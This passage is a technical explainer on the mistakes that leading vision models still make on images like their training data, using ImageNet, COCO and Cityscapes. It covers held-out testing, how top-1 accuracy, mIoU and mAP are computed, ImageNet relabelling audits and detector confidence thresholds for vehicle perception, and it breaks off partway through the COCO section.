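# Errors that high-scoring vision models still make on ImageNet, COCO and Cityscapes, and what they mean for safety

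## What held-out testing measures, and the scores reached on the three benchmarks

An autonomous machine's perception function turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a car, the input is typically a camera image, and the output depends on the task. Image classification gives the whole image one label, such as "bicycle". Object detection puts a box around each object and names it. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class, such as road, person or sky. Engineers build these functions largely from neural networks, which learn the task from labelled example images rather than from written rules for what a pedestrian looks like.

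Researchers compare such networks on public collections of labelled images. The standard ones are ImageNet for classification, COCO (Common Objects in Context) for detection, and Cityscapes for the segmentation of street scenes. The best networks reach about 91% on ImageNet, 66 out of 100 on COCO and roughly 87 out of 100 on Cityscapes, so they make mistakes even on pictures from the same source as their training images.

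Such mistakes are called in-distribution errors. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists them first among the threats for safety monitors, the components that check a perception function during operation and can trigger a safe reaction. The other threats on the list all start from unusual input, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, which has no class for dogs, or fog, a sensor fault, or black lines that someone has painted on the asphalt so that the network labels them as a lane. With an in-distribution error, the output is wrong even though the weather is ordinary, the camera works and the object belongs to a familiar class.

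Much of the research on monitoring aims to flag unfamiliar input. Ferreira and colleagues object to that aim because unfamiliar images can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. They would rather judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. Their evidence that familiar images pose a threat consists of three leaderboard scores, all below 100. These scores show that errors exist, but not how often a car would encounter one. The shortfalls of 9 points on ImageNet and 34 points on COCO are also different kinds of quantity.

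### Held-out images and the independence assumption

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (several billion numbers in the largest vision models) until its outputs agree with the reference labels on the training images. A big enough network can get almost all of those images right by effectively memorising them, so its accuracy on them is poor evidence of how it will perform on new images. Developers therefore keep some labelled images, called the held-out split, out of training and score the finished network on them.

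The step from held-out images to future ones rests on an assumption. Suppose there is a fixed probability distribution P over pairs of an image and its correct label, and that every pair, in the training split and the held-out split alike, is an independent draw from P. Statisticians shorten this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. A finished classifier then has a true error rate R, the probability that it gives the wrong label on a fresh draw from P. If it gets k of the n held-out images wrong, the estimate of R is

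R̂ = k / n

The expected value of this estimate is R, as long as nobody used those n images to build the classifier. The estimate's standard deviation is √(R(1 − R) / n).

Researchers usually score a model on 50,000 ImageNet images. A model with 91% accuracy gets about 4,500 wrong, and the standard deviation of that accuracy estimate is 0.13 percentage points. Sampling error alone would seldom move the result by more than a quarter of a point.

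The test gives a precise estimate of the network's average error rate. Testing doesn't change the network, so it will still get the same 4,500 pictures wrong, and it should get about 4,500 wrong in another 50,000 drawn in the same way. The estimate can't be used to predict which ones. It also weights all errors equally, so confusing two breeds of terrier counts as much as confusing two objects that a driver would treat very differently.

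Either half of the assumption can fail in practice. Images are no longer identically distributed once the conditions change, and researchers treat even modest changes as a separate test. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026), for example, uses ordinary Cityscapes images for its in-domain results and versions with synthetic rain and fog for its out-of-domain results. Successive video frames from a moving car are not independent, because they are nearly the same picture. An error on one usually comes with an error on the next, so a thousand frames in a row provide far less evidence than a thousand separate photographs.

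The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is also not sharp. Ferreira and colleagues count rare conditions that are underrepresented in the training images as out-of-distribution, and give an overturned truck as an example. But it is still a truck, and a large enough set of ordinary street photographs would include a few like it, so whether a failure on it is an in-distribution error depends on how one describes the source of the data. The classification is simpler for a benchmark, because the dataset's makers collected all the splits in one effort and researchers treat everything in the held-out split as in-distribution.

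### The datasets, and the difference between validation and test

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Each image has one reference label. Many of the classes are narrow, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

COCO images show everyday scenes with several objects, often crowded together or partly hidden. The dataset has 80 object categories, 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, and a detector has to find and name every instance of those categories. The training split is small by current standards, and record-setting detectors are commonly trained on Objects365, which has 2.5 million images, before they are trained on COCO.

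Of the three benchmarks, only Cityscapes resembles a car's actual input. It contains street scenes from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, at 2048 by 1024 pixels. *AD-SAM* (2025), a study of segmentation for driving, gives the standard split of the 5,000 finely labelled Cityscapes images as 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The score covers 19 classes and ignores pixels labelled "void".

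Validation and test splits are both held out from training. Developers use the validation split during development to choose settings such as the learning rate or input resolution, and to decide when to stop training. The test split is reserved for a single measurement at the end. R̂ is guaranteed to equal R on average only for the test split, because a developer who tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best on the validation images has chosen it partly for chance success on those images.

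Ferreira and colleagues describe the three scores they cite as test-split results, but common practice is looser. In *DINOv3*, a paper on a family of general-purpose vision networks from Meta, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) state openly that they use ImageNet's validation images to select settings. They train a linear classifier on top of the frozen network with thirty combinations of settings (fifteen learning rates and two values of another setting), pick the best on the validation images, and report its accuracy on those same images. They also run the chosen classifier on alternative ImageNet images and labels to check for overfitting to the validation set.

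Reporting the best of thirty combinations inflates one paper's score very little. If all thirty were equally good and their errors unrelated, the highest score would be about two standard deviations too high, or 0.3 points. The true effect is smaller because the thirty classifiers fail on mostly the same images. A bigger concern is that a whole field has reused the same 50,000 images for more than a decade, and researchers have tested for this by collecting new images.

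Cityscapes allows proper held-out testing because its test labels are not public. Developers upload their predictions to an evaluation server, which returns the score, whereas they can compute validation scores on their own computers, as the software company Ultralytics explains in its documentation. The extra step discourages people from using the test set. *A Critical Synthesis* describes scoring on the 500 validation images as standard practice, and *PILOT* (2026), a method for adding classes to a segmentation network over time, reports all its Cityscapes scores on them. *Semantic Prism* (2026) also uses these images but takes more care, since its developers fixed the length of training and several other settings without looking at validation results.

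For a few entries on the official Cityscapes results page, developers report both validation and test scores. InternImage-H, a large network from 2023, scores 87.0 on the validation split and 86.1 on the test split. CABiNet, a small, fast network, scores 76.6 and 75.9. Both models score less than a point lower on the test split. This may be because developers selected models by their validation scores, or because the 1,525 test images are harder, and two pairs of scores are too few to tell which. A one-point gap between one model's validation score and another's test score may therefore not mean that either model is better. Test scores aren't always directly comparable with each other either, because some developers add the 500 validation images to the training data before they submit.

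### What each score counts

Top-1 accuracy is the plainest of the metrics. The network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the prediction is right if the class in first place matches the reference label:

top-1 accuracy = images with a matching first-ranked class / all images

The error rate R̂ is one minus the accuracy. At 91% accuracy, nine predictions in a hundred disagree with the reference label, although some of those labels are themselves wrong.

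Segmentation needs something else, because a street scene is mostly road, buildings and sky, and a network that labelled only those correctly would still get most pixels right. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* therefore uses intersection over union, or IoU, for each class. Take the class "person". True positives (TP) are person pixels that the network labels as person, false positives (FP) are other pixels that it labels as person, and false negatives (FN) are person pixels that it labels as something else. The evaluation adds these up over the whole test set, and then

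IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

mIoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoU₁₉) / 19

An mIoU of 84.5 does not mean that 15.5% of the pixels are wrong. Consider a class with 90 true positives, 5 false positives and 5 false negatives. Its IoU is 90/100, or 0.90. Yet the class has 95 real pixels and the network found 90 of them, so its recall, the share of real pixels found, is 0.947. The IoU is lower because its denominator includes both kinds of mistake. When false positives and false negatives are equal in number, recall follows from IoU by a simple formula:

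recall = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

An IoU of 0.845 then corresponds to a recall of 0.916, so the network misses about 8% of the pixels in that class.

Averaging over classes further widens the gap between mIoU and pixel accuracy. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 950 are road and 50 belong to a pole, and the network labels ten of the pole's pixels as road. Only 1% of the pixels are wrong. The IoU is 950/960, or 0.99, for road and 40/50, or 0.80, for the pole, so the mean is 0.895. A network can therefore label nearly every pixel correctly and still have an mIoU in the high eighties, because its errors can be in classes that cover little of the image.

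Detection is the most involved, because a detector returns a list of boxes of any length, each with a class and a confidence score. The evaluation handles one class at a time:

1. Fix an overlap threshold t. The overlap between a predicted box and a reference box is again an IoU, this time of their areas.
2. Go through the predicted boxes from the most confident to the least. A box is a true positive if it overlaps a reference box by at least t and no earlier box has claimed that object. Otherwise it is a false positive, and a second box on the same object is one too.
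3. After each box, compute precision, TP / (TP + FP), and recall, TP divided by the number of real objects.
4. Plot precision p against recall r. Average precision is the area under the curve: AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr.

COCO's headline score takes the mean of AP over the 80 categories and over ten thresholds. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, gives these as 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Written out,

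mAP = (1 / 800) × the sum of AP(c, t) over all categories c and thresholds t

A detector can score 66 mAP without missing 34% of the objects, because the strict thresholds also penalize slightly misplaced boxes. For example, a detector might find every object, with no false detections, but place each 100-by-100-pixel box ten pixels too far to the left. The predicted and correct boxes would share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, giving an overlap of 0.82. That passes the seven thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80 and fails the three above them. AP is therefore 1 at seven thresholds and 0 at three, which gives an mAP of 70, even though a car could still brake correctly for a pedestrian whose box was ten pixels off.

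A second detector might draw perfect boxes and raise no false alarms, but miss 34% of the objects. Its precision would stay at 1 until the curve ended at a recall of 0.66, so its mAP would be 66. It would rank slightly below the first detector on the leaderboard, but it would be dangerous on the road. Real detectors fall between these two cases. The same survey reports large gaps between AP at the lenient threshold of 0.50 and AP over the full range, which suggests that poorly placed boxes account for a good part of the missing points.

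Low-confidence false alarms also hardly affect mAP. If a detector finds every object with a confidence of at least 0.5, a thousand false boxes at 0.1 don't change its AP, because the precision-recall curve has already reached full recall. Whoever installs the detector has to choose a confidence threshold below which the system discards boxes, and the numbers of missed objects and false alarms depend on that threshold. The benchmark score averages over all possible thresholds.

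Margins of error are also harder to calculate for IoU and AP. Both are ratios that pool the whole dataset, so the formula for the standard deviation of R̂ does not apply to them, and one would have to resample the images instead. The Cityscapes results page gives no margins of error. This makes differences of a few tenths of a point hard to interpret, and nearly all the differences between the leading models are that small.

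### The best scores, and how little they have moved

Ferreira and colleagues took the figures in their survey from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. They submitted the paper in July 2022 and revised it in June 2024, and two of the three figures are now out of date.

| Benchmark | Ferreira and colleagues | Other high scores |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 accuracy | close to 91% | 89.5%, the highest in the history that Siméoni and colleagues compile |
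| COCO, mAP | around 63 | 65.6 for DINOv3 on the validation split, or 66.1 with test-time augmentation |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 84.5 | 86.7 on the test split for the entry GEELY-ATC-SEG; 87.0 on the validation split for InternImage-H |

Test-time augmentation means running the network on several resized and mirrored copies of an image and merging the predictions. DINOv3 scores 66.1 on COCO when it processes each image at eight resolutions, half a point higher than it scores without test-time augmentation.

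The COCO result still appears to be the best published at the end of 2026. A detector that combines the networks EVA-02 and Co-DETR, both from papers that Siméoni and colleagues date to 2023 or 2024, scores 65.4, or 65.9 with augmentation. The record has therefore risen by only about 0.2 points since then, which is also what DINOv3 gains when the input resolution rises from 1536 to 2048 pixels. Siméoni and colleagues themselves describe COCO performance as mostly saturated. Their system's contribution is that it needs less training, because the main network stays frozen and only a detector of 100 million parameters learns the task.

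DINOv3 scores 86.1 on the Cityscapes validation split, or 86.7 with augmentation, below the 86.3 and 87.0 of the best earlier result its developers found. *Semantic Segmentation On Cityscapes Val*, a list by the aggregator HyperAI, has two scores above 87.0, the higher being 87.35 for SERNet-Former. That score calls for some caution, because SERNet-Former_v2, presumably the network's successor, scores 84.4 on the official test page.

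The official test scores are the better guide to progress, and they have barely changed. An entry from a 2021 conference paper already stood at 85.8, so the official table had a score above the survey's 84.5 before the survey was submitted. An entry called LeapAI has 86.4 and is listed just before one dated May 2022. By November 2024 the leading entries were at 86.7, 86.5 and 86.4. If the entries are listed in order of submission, as they seem to be, that is a gain of 0.3 points in about two and a half years.

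ImageNet shows the same flattening over a longer period. In the history that Siméoni and colleagues compile, the best accuracy rises from 59.3% in 2012 to 78.6% in 2015 and 87.5% in 2020, then more slowly to 88.6% in 2021 and 89.5% in 2023. The best entry for 2025 is 89.3%. They call this a plateau. Their numbers are lower than the survey's 91%, probably because many come from linear classifiers on frozen networks, whereas the top leaderboard models had all their parameters tuned to ImageNet. DINOv3 itself gets 88.4% with a linear classifier on the frozen network.

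A car would not run any of these record-setting models. Even without augmentation, the DINOv3 detector passes each image through a network of nearly seven billion parameters ten times, once for the whole image and once for each of nine windows. Detectors that have to keep up with a video stream are much smaller and score much lower. *VajraV1* (2025), which presents a new detector in the fast YOLO family, reports COCO scores of 53.7 for its large version and 53.8 for the large version of a rival, both about twelve points below DINOv3.

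In segmentation, fast models lose less accuracy, and the gap may be shrinking. PIDNet-S, a small network listed on the official Cityscapes page, takes about 11 milliseconds per image and scores 78.6 on the test split, eight points below the top score. Ultralytics reports up to 83.6 for its YOLO26 segmentation models, though on the validation split. By the formula for balanced errors, a drop in IoU from 0.867 to 0.786 raises the share of a class's pixels that the network misses from about 7% to about 12%.

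## ImageNet: which of the remaining errors are real

A network with 91% top-1 accuracy is marked wrong on roughly 4,500 validation images, some of which are mislabeled. A wrong answer can also be counted as correct, if the label contains the same mistake. Several teams have re-examined the images to measure how often each happens.

### What can be wrong with a label

ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class name, then asked people whether the class was present in the pictures. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out that this question gives people no other class to compare, so they can accept "quill" for a feather boa or "passenger car" for a school bus. Both are label errors, meaning that the reference label names something the picture doesn't show. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found a suspension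 bridge labelled "pier" and a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look almost the same to a non-expert, and the team confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

More often, a label is correct but incomplete. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes, but the answer "monitor" counts as an error. The label may not even name the main object. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a picture with a groom and a gown in the foreground whose label is "picket fence".

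Some classes also overlap. The list has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both "laptop" and "notebook". It also has "tusker", for any animal with tusks, so a picture of an African elephant with tusks has two right answers.

Duplicate images show how arbitrary ImageNet's single labels can be. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set, all labelled differently from the originals. A large network they tested matched the validation label on only 42.5% of these images. When they accepted any class that is in the picture, its accuracy was 93.4% on the duplicates they could score this way.

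Researchers therefore also report multi-label accuracy, the share of images for which the predicted class is one of the classes that reviewers judge valid. The method for deciding which classes are valid differs a good deal between studies.

### Early relabelling, and how well people do

Beyer and colleagues used networks to propose the labels. From 19 networks, they picked six whose proposals together covered 97% of the labels that experts had given to 256 trial images. If every network's prediction matched an image's original label, the team kept that label. For the remaining 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged whether each proposed class was present. The new label set, ReaL ("reassessed labels"), covers 46,837 images, because the team dropped 3,163 for which no proposed label was accepted.

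The original labels agree with ReaL on only 90.0% of those images, and two of the networks did slightly better, at about 90.5%. Beyer and colleagues also found that among the weaker half of their networks, each extra point of top-1 accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points on ReaL, but among the stronger half it went with only 0.51. Some of the later gains on ImageNet were therefore specific to the original labels.

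Shankar and colleagues used trained reviewers instead of crowd workers. Three reviewers spent three months judging every distinct answer that 72 networks had given on about 40,000 images. Half of the images came from the validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a later set collected in the same way. The reviewers found that 18.2% of the validation images had more than one valid class.

To measure human accuracy, five of the researchers then trained on the class list, wrote a guide of some 400 pages to its finer distinctions, and labelled 1,000 validation images each. Their multi-label accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%, compared with 95.5% for the best network at the time. Most of their errors were on animals. There were only ten images that all five got wrong: nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, they scored between 97.0% and 99.1%, while the best network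 scored 95.0%.

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious ImageNet labels and had crowd workers check them. They estimated that 5.83% of labels were plainly wrong, according to Vasudevan and colleagues. The true rate could be higher because this method misses wrong labels that the algorithm doesn't flag, and later relabelling has put it at roughly twice that figure.

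### Five experts and 676 apparent mistakes

By 2022 the best networks had passed 90% top-1 accuracy and made few enough mistakes for people to check every one. Vasudevan and colleagues did this for ViT-3B, a Google network with three billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy. On the 20,000 validation images for which Shankar and colleagues had listed the valid classes, ViT-3B had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

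Nobody had judged 221 of these before, because no earlier network had given the same answer. Five reviewers each examined all 221. When they disagreed, they discussed the image, heard the minority's case, and then voted. Discussion changed a fair number of results because one person had noticed something the others had missed. One image showed a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and concluded that "taxi cab" was correct because the car's model and style of licence plate matched.

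The panel struck out 140 of the 221, then another 158 while sorting the remaining 536 mistakes by kind. In all, it removed 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%), either because the prediction was correct or unclear or because the original label was wrong or problematic. The other 378 are real errors, which put the network's multi-label accuracy at 97.9%.

| Kind of error | Share of the 378 | Example |
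|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: confusion of two similar classes | 64.0% | a wall clock taken for a sundial |
| Fine-grained, with an object outside the class list | 14.3% | a chinchilla, which has no class, taken for a hamster |
| Spurious: the surroundings suggest an object that isn't there | 13.8% | a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer, taken for a desktop computer |
| Non-prototypical: an unusual example of its class | 7.9% | an odd-looking stove taken for a hamper |

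The panel also rated the severity of each mistake. A major mistake is obviously wrong to a person who knows the class definitions, such as mistaking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. A minor mistake is subtler, such as mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog. About 154 of the 378 mistakes (40.7%) were major.

That figure gives a rate of major errors per image. The 676 apparent mistakes made up 3.7% of the images scored, so the evaluation must have covered about 676 / 0.037 ≈ 18,300 images, somewhat fewer than the full 20,000. Then

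all confirmed errors: 378 / 18,300 ≈ 2.1%

major errors: 154 / 18,300 ≈ 0.8%

By top-1 accuracy, the same network is wrong on 10.5% of images, but only about one image in 120 has an error that a person would call obvious. Severity here measures how obvious a mistake is, not how much harm it could do. The network also has no small set of weak classes that more training data could fix. Most confused pairs came up only once or twice, and the most frequent, such as "American chameleon" and "green lizard", came up five times.

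The panel repeated the exercise with Greedy Soups, a network with 90.9% top-1 accuracy, which made 249 confirmed errors. Of these, 35.7% were major, and the network's major-error rate was about 0.5%. The top-1 error rate fell by about an eighth between the two networks, from 10.5% to 9.1%, but the number of confirmed errors fell by a third. Most of that improvement doesn't show up in top-1 accuracy because so many of the remaining top-1 errors are faults in the labels, which a better network can't fix.

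Both networks also beat the best of the five people from the earlier experiment. On the same 1,000 images with the updated labels, that person scores 97.4%, ViT-3B 97.8% and Greedy Soups 98.6%. On objects, the person is still slightly ahead, with 99.0% against 98.8% for the better network.

### ImageNet-M, a test made of obvious mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues made a small test called ImageNet-M from some of the major errors. They checked ViT-3B's major mistakes against three other networks: Greedy Soups, a network pre-trained on Instagram pictures, and a version of Google's CoCa that matches images to class names without training on ImageNet's labels. They kept the 68 images on which at least three of the four networks made a major mistake. They also tried to list every valid class for these images, including classes no network had yet predicted, so that a perfect score should be possible.

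ViT-3B gets none of the 68 images right because of how they were selected. The Instagram network gets 9 right, Greedy Soups 19 and the untuned CoCa 24. The best result among networks not used to select the images is 42, or 62%, from a version of CoCa fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has 91.0% top-1 accuracy. This 2022 result is still the best known, as scores for newer networks are hard to find.

Most older networks get between 10 and 25 of the 68 images right, going back to AlexNet from 2012, which has a top-1 accuracy of only 56% on ImageNet. The selection kept only images that strong networks fail on, so these scores don't show that AlexNet is better than Greedy Soups. They make the strong networks used in the selection look much worse than they are. With 68 images, a score near 62% has a standard deviation of about six percentage points. The jump to 42 is too large to be chance, and it suggests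 that a better network could avoid many of these mistakes. The scores don't measure how often networks fail on ordinary images.

### Sorting the errors by program

A panel of experts can't review every new network. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that does the sorting, and applied it to 962 networks. It starts from every disagreement with the original label and tries the mildest explanation first:

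1. If the predicted class means the same as the labelled one or includes it, as "tusker" does for an African elephant, the program counts the prediction as correct. It does the same if the prediction is on the list of valid classes for the image.
2. If the predicted and correct classes belong to the same group of look-alikes, the error is fine-grained. The researchers sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 such groups by hand.
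3. To find objects outside the class list, the program retrieves the ten most similar training images. If one of them belongs to the same group as the prediction, a second network chooses the best name for the object from a longer list of words. If that name is not an ImageNet class, the error is fine-grained with an object outside the list.
4. For unusual examples of a class, the program looks the image up in the expert panel's list.
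5. If the predicted class often appears in the same pictures as the correct one, as skis do with ski masks, the error is spurious.

Errors for which the program finds no milder explanation count as severe "model failures". Their share of all errors falls as top-1 accuracy rises. For man-made objects, it falls slowly at first, then about three times as fast once a network passes 80% top-1 accuracy. For the best networks, the program finds a milder explanation for up to 95% of the top-1 errors and 85% of the multi-label errors. At equal accuracy, networks trained on more images also have a smaller share of severe failures.

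Vasudevan and colleagues found no significant difference in severity between their two networks' errors. The results are compatible, because the share of major errors did fall, from 40.7% to 35.7%, and a few hundred errors from two networks of similar accuracy are too few to establish a trend.

However, the two studies define "severe" differently. The program leaves 62 of ViT-3B's 378 errors unexplained, while the panel called about 154 major. An error can have a known explanation and still be glaring, like the desktop computer that wasn't there. The program also picks the mildest explanation that fits. Excluding the unexplained errors, its category matches the panel's in 73% of cases, but most of those matches are fine-grained errors. Of the 52 errors the panel called spurious, the program classified only 7 that way. Its overall trend is more reliable than its counts of individual kinds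 of error, except for fine-grained ones.

### Relabelling from scratch

All of these studies looked for errors where a network disagreed with a label. A group at the Czech Technical University in Prague asked trained annotators to relabel the images, whether or not any network had disagreed with the old label. In 2026 the group published new labels for 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, by Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, used these labels to rescore a range of networks. The most accurate was EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels.

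| Outcome of the relabelling | Images | EVA-02's accuracy on the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, the same as the old label | 16,177 (51.8%) | 96.4% |
| Several valid classes, including the old label | 10,756 (34.4%) | 96.4% |
| One valid class, contradicting the old label | 1,894 (6.1%) | 26.8% |
| Several valid classes, none of them the old label | 1,078 (3.5%) | 30.8% |
| No valid class | 1,345 (4.3%) | any answer counts as right |

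EVA-02 scores 90.13% on the old labels and 90.04% on the new ones. The scores are close because two faults of top-1 accuracy on the old labels almost exactly cancel out. On 5.7% of images, EVA-02 is right only by the new labels, so the old score wrongly counted an error. (Some of these images have no valid class, so any answer passes.) On another 5.8%, it is right only by the old labels, so the old score gave it credit for a wrong answer. It is right under both sets of labels on only 84.37% of images.

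The 5.8% amounts to about 1,800 images. These must all be among the 2,972 images that have a valid class but whose old label the annotators rejected, because on the other images an answer that matches the old label is also right by the new labels. EVA-02 therefore repeated the rejected label on about 61% of those 2,972 images. It named a class that the annotators had found in the picture on 28%, and gave some other answer on the remaining 11%.

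With 1,000 classes to choose from, a network is unlikely to give the same wrong answer so often by chance. It probably learned the systematic mistakes made by the people and search engines that produced the labels. The training and validation images went through the same procedure, so if a search for one kind of snake tends to return pictures of another, the wrong name appears in both sets, and a network that has learned it scores well on the validation images.

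Another possible explanation is that the old labels were right and the new annotators wrong. The annotators were not experts, and Kisel and colleagues found many doubtful cases among the images whose old label was contradicted. They ran a second pass over those images where GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, disagreed with the new labels. The annotators saw GPT-4o's answer but not its name. When an image had a single new label, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the label about half of the time. GPT-4o disagreed on about half of the contradicted single-label images, so the second pass changed the labels of roughly a quarter of them. GPT-4o's answer isn't necessarily the old label, but the new labels changed too often to be a firm standard.

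Comparing networks doesn't show whether the old or new labels are correct. GPT-4o scores 76.4% on the old labels, far below EVA-02, but on the images whose single label was contradicted, it scores 38.3% to EVA-02's 26.8%. Kisel and colleagues take this as a sign that networks trained on ImageNet's labels have adapted to them. But the same pattern would appear if the old labels were correct, since a network would then lose points for giving the correct answer.

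Better evidence comes from images on which the old label is valid but is only one of several, because nobody has to decide whose labels are right. Beyer and colleagues looked at pictures labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the valid classes at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but two strong networks matched it 71.1% of the time. Part of the gap could arise because the computer is often the main object in a picture found by searching for computers. Still, the best networks beat the random picker across most of the 253 ambiguous classes that the researchers examined, including near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook", where prominence can't explain much.

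The Prague group has since relabelled the whole validation set. Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the old labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have several valid classes and 3.8% have none. A second round of checking is under way, and they expect it to lead to only minor changes. EVA-02 scores 91.33% on the old labels and 91.38% on the new ones, leaving out the images without a valid class. On single-label images whose old label was contradicted, it scores 35.6%, which is higher than in the partial set but still the lowest of the ten networks compared.

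*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet get wrong. Of the images the annotators could decide on, 61% have a wrong label and another 26% have a correct label but show several objects. Only 11%, or 204 images (0.4% of the validation set), show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the networks recognised. An image that every network gets wrong is therefore more likely to have a bad label than to be difficult, and test sets built from such images also contain bad labels. ImageNet-Hard is one such set, and Guo found that 32% of the images it takes from ImageNet have no correct label.

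Some images are genuinely hard. Guo found 444 that most of the 66 classifiers get wrong, even though both ReaL and the Prague labels confirm the original label as the only valid one. A further 36 classifiers average 44% accuracy on these images.

### Why one audit leaves 2% error and another 10%

ViT-3B and EVA-02 have nearly the same top-1 accuracy, at 89.5% and 90.1%. Yet the expert panel found an error rate of 2.1% for ViT-3B, while EVA-02's error rate was 10.0% under the Prague group's first relabelling. The networks are too similar to explain this fivefold difference.

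The choice of classes explains little of the difference. Kisel and colleagues left out most wild animals because they are hard to label, whereas the panel's images cover all 1,000 classes. But when they added the missing classes, EVA-02's error rate fell only to 8.6%. The wild-animal labels are also about as accurate as the rest. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick had ecologists check all 13,450 wild-animal validation images and found 12% mislabelled, the same share as in the whole validation set.

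Scoring rules may matter somewhat more. According to Peychev and colleagues, the standard procedure for the panel's label set is to drop problematic images and count unclear predictions as correct. The dropped images probably explain why the panel's figures imply about 18,300 images instead of 20,000, and some of them would presumably have added errors. The Prague group's rule is also lenient, since any answer counts as correct on images without a valid class. Leaving those images out, as the group did in its later study, would raise EVA-02's error rate on the partial set from 10.0% to 10.4%.

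Most of the gap arises because the two teams reviewed different images. The panel started from the network's apparent mistakes, and Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore never examined an image if every network gave the same wrong answer as the label. The Prague annotators did examine such images, and answers that match a rejected label make up 5.8 of EVA-02's 10.0 percentage points of error. Without them its error rate is 4.2%, close to the 3.7% that ViT-3B had before the panel's review. The panel then looked at each of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes individually and struck out 44% of them. Nobody has done this for EVA-02, and some of the answers behind its 4.2% would probably prove valid too.

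So the two audits mostly agree about the mistakes that both could find. They differ over the 5.8%, and how many of those count as real errors depends on how much one trusts the new labels. ReaL and the Prague labels were both made carefully, but Guo found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. According to ReaL, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong, and according to the Prague labels, 11.1% are, excluding images on which the annotators were unsure.

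Whether an error is real also depends on what the class name means. The panel used the validation images as the guide to each class, even where these clashed with the reviewers' own understanding of the word. By that standard, a network that follows ImageNet's conventions is right, which is fair for comparing networks on ImageNet. But when a machine acts on the answer, a wrong name is an error even if the labels contain it too. Testing on a held-out split can't reveal such errors when the same procedure produced the training and test labels, because the network has learned the same mistakes that the test labels contain.

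## COCO: how detectors miss, invent and misplace objects

A classifier must label every ImageNet picture, so it can fail only by giving the wrong label. A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, put the box in the wrong place, or give the object the wrong label. These errors have very different consequences when a car is approaching a pedestrian, but mAP combines them into one number.

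### How the evaluation matches boxes to objects

COCO's evaluation handles each class separately. It goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident and pairs each with at most one object that it overlaps enough. Unpaired boxes are false positives, and unpaired objects are false negatives.

Some mistakes count twice. A dog reported as a cat is a false positive for "cat" and leaves a false negative for "dog". If the overlap threshold is 0.50, a person box with an overlap of 0.49 is also both a false positive and a false negative, even though the detector found the person.

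COCO's annotators could mark a dense group as a single crowd region instead of outlining every member. The evaluation then ignores predicted boxes in that region that don't match an individually labeled object, as Bolya, Foley and colleagues explain in *TIDE* (2020). A detector's score is therefore the same whether it finds or misses the unlabeled people in a crowd.

The evaluation computes the AP by pooling the boxes from all images into one list per class, sorting each list by confidence, and smoothing the precision-recall curve so that precision never rises as recall grows. It counts at most 100 boxes per image. Bolya and colleagues note that many detectors reach this limit by adding low-confidence boxes, because a few of them may be right and raise the AP.

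### Choosing the confidence threshold

AP uses confidence scores only to rank detections. Halving every score would leave AP unchanged, but a system that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 would then discard practically all of them.

Two detectors can also have nearly the same AP but very different miss rates when each has its own well-chosen threshold. Suppose a test set contains 100 people. Detector A returns 70 correct boxes and nothing else, so its AP is 0.70. Detector B's 40 most confident boxes are also correct. After those, it raises three false alarms before finding each further person, so finding all 100 people produces 180 false alarms. When it has found k of the further people, its precision is (40 + k) / (40 + 4k), and its AP, the area under its precision-recall curve, is 0.69.

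| Confidence threshold | A: people missed | A: false alarms | B: people missed | B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High enough that nine boxes in ten are right | 30 | 0 | 59 | 3 |
| Zero, so every box counts | 30 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

If the car brakes for every box, it needs the high threshold, and B misses almost twice as many people as A. If a second sensor can weed out false alarms cheaply, B is much the better choice, because no threshold will recover the 30 people for whom A has no box. (A monitor that only inspects boxes won't notice them either.)

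The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a box is right, M the cost of a missed object and F the cost of a false alarm. Keeping the box pays when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

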